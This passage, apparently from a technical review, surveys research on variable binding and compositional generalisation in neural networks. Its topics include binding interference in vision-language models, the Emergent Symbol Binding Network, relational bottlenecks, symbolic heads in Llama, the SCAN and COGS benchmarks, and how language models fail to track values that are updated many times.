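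Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found signs of the same interference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its vectors for coloured letters correlated more strongly with a code in which letters share features (0.93) than with one that represents each combination of colour and letter separately (0.63). When the model searched for a green T, its attention to the distractors went mainly to those that shared a feature with the target, such as green Ls and red Ts. Shared features let a network generalise to new combinations, but they also cause this interference.

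They then trained two versions of the model. One answered directly, while the other first pointed to each object by listing its coordinates, shape and colour. Both learned to find a single target among 49 distractors almost perfectly. When the pictures contained more targets, which should make the search easier, only the pointing version stayed accurate. Both versions were also trained to count up to ten objects. When tested with more, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%, while the pointing version continued to do well. Results were similar for Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

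All three models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, so these experiments show how binding errors can arise but do not show that today's leading models still make them. The direct version's failure also shows that a model can reach high training accuracy through a shortcut, as the transformer that learned to follow chains of assignments did.

To see what pointing does inside a model, Haputhanthri and colleagues studied Molmo-7B, whose developers had already trained it to point. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention moved to the corresponding object, most clearly in layer 19. When they replaced its attention to one object with its attention to a later one in the list, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping those in between. Pointing therefore makes the model bind one object at a time, as Treisman proposed for people. The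 training method needs example lists of coordinates for each task, which Haputhanthri and colleagues think is unlikely to be practical for a broad range of tasks.

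## Generalising to new fillers, new combinations and longer chains

Tests with new fillers, new combinations, more bindings or longer chains can each show whether a network has learned a general rule. Failures on these tests can have different causes, and some of the best-known failures turned out to have little to do with binding.

### A controller that never sees the fillers

Marcus's copying network failed because it had tied its rule to the digits in its training data. In *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) designed the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which can't tie its rule to particular fillers because the part that learns the rule never receives them.

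The ESBN looks at a series of pictures one at a time. An encoder turns each picture into a vector, and a separate controller, an LSTM, produces a role vector. The network stores the two side by side in a memory. When a new picture arrives, the network matches its vector against the stored picture vectors, as attention does, and returns a weighted average of the role vectors beside them. The controller receives only this result. (The paper calls the controller's vectors keys. In attention they would be value vectors, since they are what a match returns.)

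Suppose the pictures are dog, cat, dog. The third picture matches the first, so the controller gets back the role vector it wrote at step one. For dog, cat, cat, it gets back the one from step two. The sequence plane, car, plane gives the controller the same input as dog, cat, dog, so anything it has learned about the ABA pattern carries over.

At the second picture, the memory has only one entry, so softmax gives it a weight of 1 whether or not it matches. The ESBN therefore also returns a confidence value, σ(γs + β), where s is the dot product, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and γ and β are learned. If γ = 10 and β = −5, a perfect match (s = 1) gives 0.993 and no match (s = 0) gives 0.007. Removing the confidence value made the ESBN worse at tasks about whether two things match, but not at tasks where it only had to find the best match.

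Webb and colleagues used pictures of 100 written characters and tested the networks only on characters kept out of training. The four tasks were to say whether two characters were the same, pick the pair with the same relation as a given pair, find the missing member of a set of three, and complete an ABA, ABB or AAA pattern. The table shows accuracy (%) in the hardest condition, where training used only five characters, or two for the first task. The Neural Turing Machine and Metalearned Neural Memory also have an external memory, but their controllers receive the pictures' vectors.

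| Network | Same or different | Same relation | Missing member | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESBN | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Transformer | 72.3 | 79.8 | 32.1 | 67.1 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 53.3 | 80.1 | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| Metalearned Neural Memory | 52.3 | 50.0 | 32.2 | 61.5 |
| ESBN without normalisation | 50.1 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 95.2 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

With two characters, the first task has only four training problems, yet the ESBN got every test problem right. The most likely cause of its advantage is that its controller is isolated from the picture vectors, although the networks differ in other ways too. Attention can't explain the advantage, because the transformer also has attention and the ESBN reads its memory in almost the same way. Having a memory can't explain it either. A cleaner ablation would give the ESBN's controller the picture vectors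 and change nothing else.

However, isolating the controller wasn't enough by itself. The last ESBN row gives results without a normalisation step that all the other networks in the table used, which rescales the picture vectors in each problem relative to one another. Without it, the ESBN fell to chance on two tasks. Webb and colleagues caution that some networks failed to converge without this step and that they didn't tune them further.

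The transformer also did much better when trained on 15 characters instead of five, scoring at least 92% on all four tasks when tested on the other 85. So a network without isolation can learn to accept new fillers, but it needs more fillers in training.

### The relational bottleneck and its cost

In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023), Webb, Frankland and colleagues treat the ESBN as one case of a general principle. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that passes on the relations between items and holds back the items themselves. The simplest example is CoRelNet, which computes the dot product of every pair of items and gives later layers only the resulting table. If different animals have orthogonal vectors of length 1, the tables are

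| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog, cat, dog | (1,0,1) | (0,1,0) | (1,0,1) |
| dog, cat, cat | (1,0,0) | (0,1,1) | (0,1,1) |

Each cell lists one item's dot products with all three. Any other ABA series gives the first row.

The review explains why this should save data. A network has to turn its input X into a representation Z from which it can predict the answer Y. Ideally, Z would minimise I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), where I is the information two variables share and β sets how much prediction matters relative to compression. Finding such a Z from examples is hard in general. But if the answer depends only on relations, a network restricted to relations has far fewer representations to search through, and they still include one with enough information to predict Y.

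Many answers depend on more than relations. "If x chases y, then y is ahead of x" holds for any filler, but a guess about who will win the chase depends on whether x is a cheetah or a tortoise. A strict bottleneck discards that information. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that human reasoning mixes abstract and concrete influences, and suggest a graded bottleneck that lets some content through.

Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, keep both kinds of information. Some heads in their Dual Attention Transformer return content in the usual way. Others are relational heads, which return

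Σᵢ αᵢ (r(x, yᵢ)W_r + sᵢW_s)

Here αᵢ is the usual attention weight on item yᵢ, and r(x, yᵢ) is a list of dot products that compare yᵢ with the receiving item x in several respects. The symbol sᵢ identifies yᵢ, for example by its position, without fully describing it. W_r and W_s are trained matrices. Without sᵢ, the information passed to x would indicate that something matched but not what. Including sᵢ is similar to Bengio's proposal to send the sender's name along with a value.

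Altabaa and Lafferty report that the mixed design needed less data and fewer parameters on tasks ranging from artificial relational puzzles to language modelling and images. This is a good reason not to isolate the fillers completely in a general-purpose model. Their results don't show whether a mixed model could match the ESBN when trained on only five characters, since its ordinary heads allow it to tie rules to particular fillers again.

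### Symbol abstraction in language models

Language models have no such bottleneck, but one appears to have learned something similar. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and an unfinished third, all made of random tokens. The model completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time.

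They found three groups of attention heads at work:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, look back from the last token of an example to the earlier token that matches it. They pass on mainly where in the example that token was, and so whether the last token is an A or a B.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use these labels to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, fetch the token that fills the predicted variable in the unfinished example.

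To separate the variable from its filler, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "dog cat dog" and "cat dog dog". Both end in "dog", but "dog" is an A in the first and a B in the second. Moving the outputs of the abstraction heads from one example to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern. Turning off the most influential heads in any of the three groups quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. With the least influential heads in the same layers, they had to turn off almost all of them to get the same effect.

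These results come from sets of only 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly. Llama had also seen all the random tokens in training, so the test is less demanding than the ESBN's, which used new characters. The abstraction heads' outputs still carried some information about which token was the filler. Yang and colleagues think this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. If so, Llama has something like the graded bottleneck that the review proposed.

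To study what makes such heads appear, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task, with one complete example and one to finish. At the token that decides between ABA and ABB, they subtracted the average state for one pattern and added the average state for the other. The "flip rate" is how often the answer then switched to match the added pattern. They took most measurements when a network first reached 95% accuracy.

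| What they varied | Low variety | Flip rate | High variety | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 100 tokens | 5% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
| Patterns to learn, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The networks with 100 tokens and two patterns answered well despite their low flip rate, so correct answers don't require this mechanism. With much more training, their flip rate rose sharply too.

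Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that might have been responsible. Using the same matrix for queries, keys and values left the flip rate at 100%. Replacing dot products with a small network lowered it only to about 90%. An ordinary feed-forward network with no attention also reached 100%, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. They conclude that varied data, not architecture, is the main cause.

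A task much closer to variable binding gave a similar result. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall", and the feed-forward network again reached a flip rate of 100%. Its fixed wiring selected the right filler for whichever name came last, which contradicts a strict reading of the third premise of the argument for dynamic binding.

But there were always two pairs, in the same places. A feed-forward network can learn one comparison for each place, much as Geiger and colleagues' network learned equality. A third pair would need connections that training hadn't changed. Testing both networks with more pairs than they had trained on, or with the pairs in new places, would show whether attention matters for binding when the number of pairs isn't fixed. These networks also trained on millions of examples, and the ESBN on hundreds or thousands, so variety in the data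 may replace a built-in bias, but only with far more examples.

### New combinations of familiar items

Two benchmarks, SCAN and COGS, shaped the debate about whether networks can generalise to new combinations. In one version of SCAN (Lake and Baroni, 2018), a network sees the command "jump" only on its own during training and then has to combine it with other words. COGS (2020) tests networks on sentences that combine words and structures in ways absent from training. The transformer released with COGS scored nearly 100% on sentences like those in training and 35% on the new combinations.

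*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that much of the failure came from the training procedure, which made it weaker evidence against transformers than it had seemed. Researchers commonly stop training when accuracy on held-back examples no longer improves. On COGS, those examples resembled the training set, and the network soon got almost all of them right. Training therefore stopped while its accuracy on new combinations was still rising. Turning off early stopping in the original code, with no other changes, raised that accuracy from 35% to 65%.

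Their best model reached 81%. Most of the further gain probably came from changing the size of the position codes relative to the word vectors, since their own transformer scored 62% without any rescaling and 80% with the position codes scaled down. The training data can't explain the improvement because it never changed. All these versions got every ordinary validation sentence right, so validation accuracy, the usual measure of progress, couldn't distinguish them.

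A harder test reverses roles that were fixed in training, as when "cats" has only ever been an agent and now has to be a patient. In the most extreme condition of Li and Webb's pattern task, half of the tokens appeared only as A in training and half only as B, and the test swapped them. Networks trained with 100 tokens failed, while those trained with a large vocabulary succeeded. The feed-forward network also failed with 100 tokens and made no errors with 10,000. Perhaps the roles of 100 tokens are easy to memorise, but with thousands of tokens it is easier to learn the rule.

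Another way to discourage memorisation is to change the bindings from one task to the next. Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer on a stream of small artificial languages, where the same word could mean different things in different languages. Remembering a word's meaning from an earlier language did not help, so the network had to infer it from the examples it was given, and it learned to combine new words systematically. Russin and colleagues suggest that the pretraining of language models works partly in the same way. Ordinary text resembles such a stream, since each story or program introduces its own names and establishes what they refer to.

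According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), a 2022 study of translating sentences into formal queries found that larger models fine-tuned for the task did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Larger models did improve when they learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them. More recently, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that standard networks could generalise to new combinations given more data and larger networks, as long as the training tasks covered enough of the possible ones.

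Generalisation to new combinations seems to depend heavily on how varied the training data is. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Uselis, Dittadi and Oh tested vision models on unfamiliar combinations of familiar properties, and accuracy dropped by between 27% and 95%. Adding more pictures of the same combinations wasn't enough to fix this, but increasing the number of values a property could take did help, even with the same total number of pictures. Holding that total fixed is necessary for testing claims about scale, because a larger dataset usually contains more combinations as well as more examples.

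### Reassigning the same variable many times

A transformer keeps every assignment it has read, so a variable that changes often has many old values stored under the same key. These make the latest value harder to retrieve, a problem that psychologists studying memory call proactive interference. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models with lists of updates such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". Each of 46 categories received between 3 and 400 values, in shuffled order, and the model had to give the latest value for each category.

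Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. It reached zero for many models, though the largest declined more slowly. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same category, but invented values became more common at the highest loads.

The decline depends on more than text length. Wang and Sun kept the list the same length and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got almost everything right when it tracked two categories, but less than 5% right when it tracked all 46. The order of the updates also matters, not just the number of old values. When the updates came in a strict sequence instead of shuffled, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold and then dropped abruptly.

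Attention might do poorly with many assignments because it can imitate overwriting by giving later positions a bonus, but that bonus then does little to favour the latest value. If the bonus rises evenly by 5 from the first assignment to the last, the latest value gets 92% of the weight with three assignments, 10% with 50 and 1.3% with 400. That is still the largest weight, but with 400 assignments the latest value has only about 1% more weight than the one before, so a little noise could change the answer.

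*Learning to Forget* (2026) blames the architecture more directly, arguing that attention can't selectively inhibit old entries. This seems too strong, because attention can evidently give old entries less weight when the text has a clear boundary, even though it can't delete them. Wang and Sun found that telling a model to forget earlier values raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and errors then clustered around the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange, in which the assistant had already answered a question about the earlier values and the user then started a new list, worked much better. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45.

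Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, extended the test to 39 models and up to 300 values per category. They asked the models for either the first or the latest value. With 300 values, the models averaged 25% accuracy on the first value and 3% on the latest. The scores in the table combine accuracy at all list lengths and have a maximum of about 188.

| Model | First value | Latest value |
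| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 162.5 | 124.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o3 | 185.8 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 155.4 | 55.6 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 160.6 | 21.0 |

Every model recalled the first value better than the latest, but the gap varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the latest value almost as well as the first, so a large gap isn't inevitable in models of this kind. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

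Written reasoning didn't appear to help. The six models that Chattaraj and Raj classed as reasoning models averaged about 55 on the latest value, compared with about 91 for the others. Wang and Sun had compared four models with and without reasoning, and only the weakest improved. A model could in principle write down the current values as it goes, but with 46 categories and hundreds of updates this takes a lot of writing. Wang and Sun's reasoning models ran out of room at around 100 updates or fewer.

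Running out of room may also account for some of the lowest scores. A model that was perfect with three values and scored zero from ten onwards would get 22.0, which is what both o1 and o4-mini got. It is hard to believe that ten values would confuse a model that recalled the first value almost perfectly among 300. Truncated or unreadable answers seem at least as likely, especially as 42.5% of all errors on the latest value were cases where the model gave no value. (Chattaraj and Raj also counted GPT-5 as a non-reasoning model, although it can reason before it answers.)

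Wang and Sun found that larger open models resisted interference better, while Chattaraj and Raj found no significant effect of size on recalling the latest value. However, Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the sizes of proprietary models, and they list GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano all at 2.5 trillion parameters. Nano is presumably much smaller, and its score was about a fifth of GPT-5's, so better estimates might reveal an effect. Both studies found that context window length made no difference.

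Neither study looked inside the models, so the role of attention remains a guess. Researchers could test it by training a transformer and a delta-rule hybrid on the same text and giving both the same lists. The delta rule overwrites old values, so if attention's growing store is the cause, the hybrid's performance should decline more slowly. If both declined equally, the training data would be a more likely cause, since few ordinary texts change the same fact 300 times. A model that can run code can avoid the problem with a short program that overwrites each value in a table.

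### Longer inputs and longer chains

SCAN also has a length test, in which the network trains on short action sequences and has to produce longer ones. Standard transformers failed it almost completely. Csordás and colleagues traced much of the failure to absolute position codes, which give a token's distance from the start. A network with these codes tends to learn to stop at the positions where its training sequences stopped. A relative code gives the distance between two tokens, and most of the distances in a longer sequence also occur in the training sequences.

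The table shows accuracy (%) on sequences longer than any in training. The networks in the last column also use the same weights in every layer.

| Longest training sequence | Absolute positions | Relative positions | Relative positions, shared layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 25 | 19 | 31 | 71 |
| 26 | 29 | 61 | 100 |
| 27 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 24 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

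The first two columns differ only in the position code, so comparing them isolates its effect. The low scores in the top row have another cause. With a limit of 22 tokens, training leaves out some combinations of commands entirely, and these make up 80% of the test. Most of the remaining difficulty is therefore in handling new combinations.

Sharing weights across layers helps because it makes one copy of an operation available at every step, just as dynamic binding lets one copy of a rule serve every filler. Without sharing, a transformer usually carries out successive operations in successive layers, each with its own weights. If it has learned an operation only in layer 2, it can't apply that operation in layer 5.

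This should matter most for chains, where each step uses the result of the last. The closest test in the paper by Csordás and colleagues is PCFG, a set of list-editing tasks with nested operations, such as copying a list and then reversing the copy. They raised accuracy from 50% to 85% on sequences longer than those in training. But longer problems can have longer lists as well as more operations, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of chain length.

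A stricter test would keep the lengths of the text and the answer fixed and change only the number of links in the chain. Wu and colleagues' experiment with symbolic programs comes closest to this. Their transformer could follow chains much longer than any in training, even though its layers didn't share weights.
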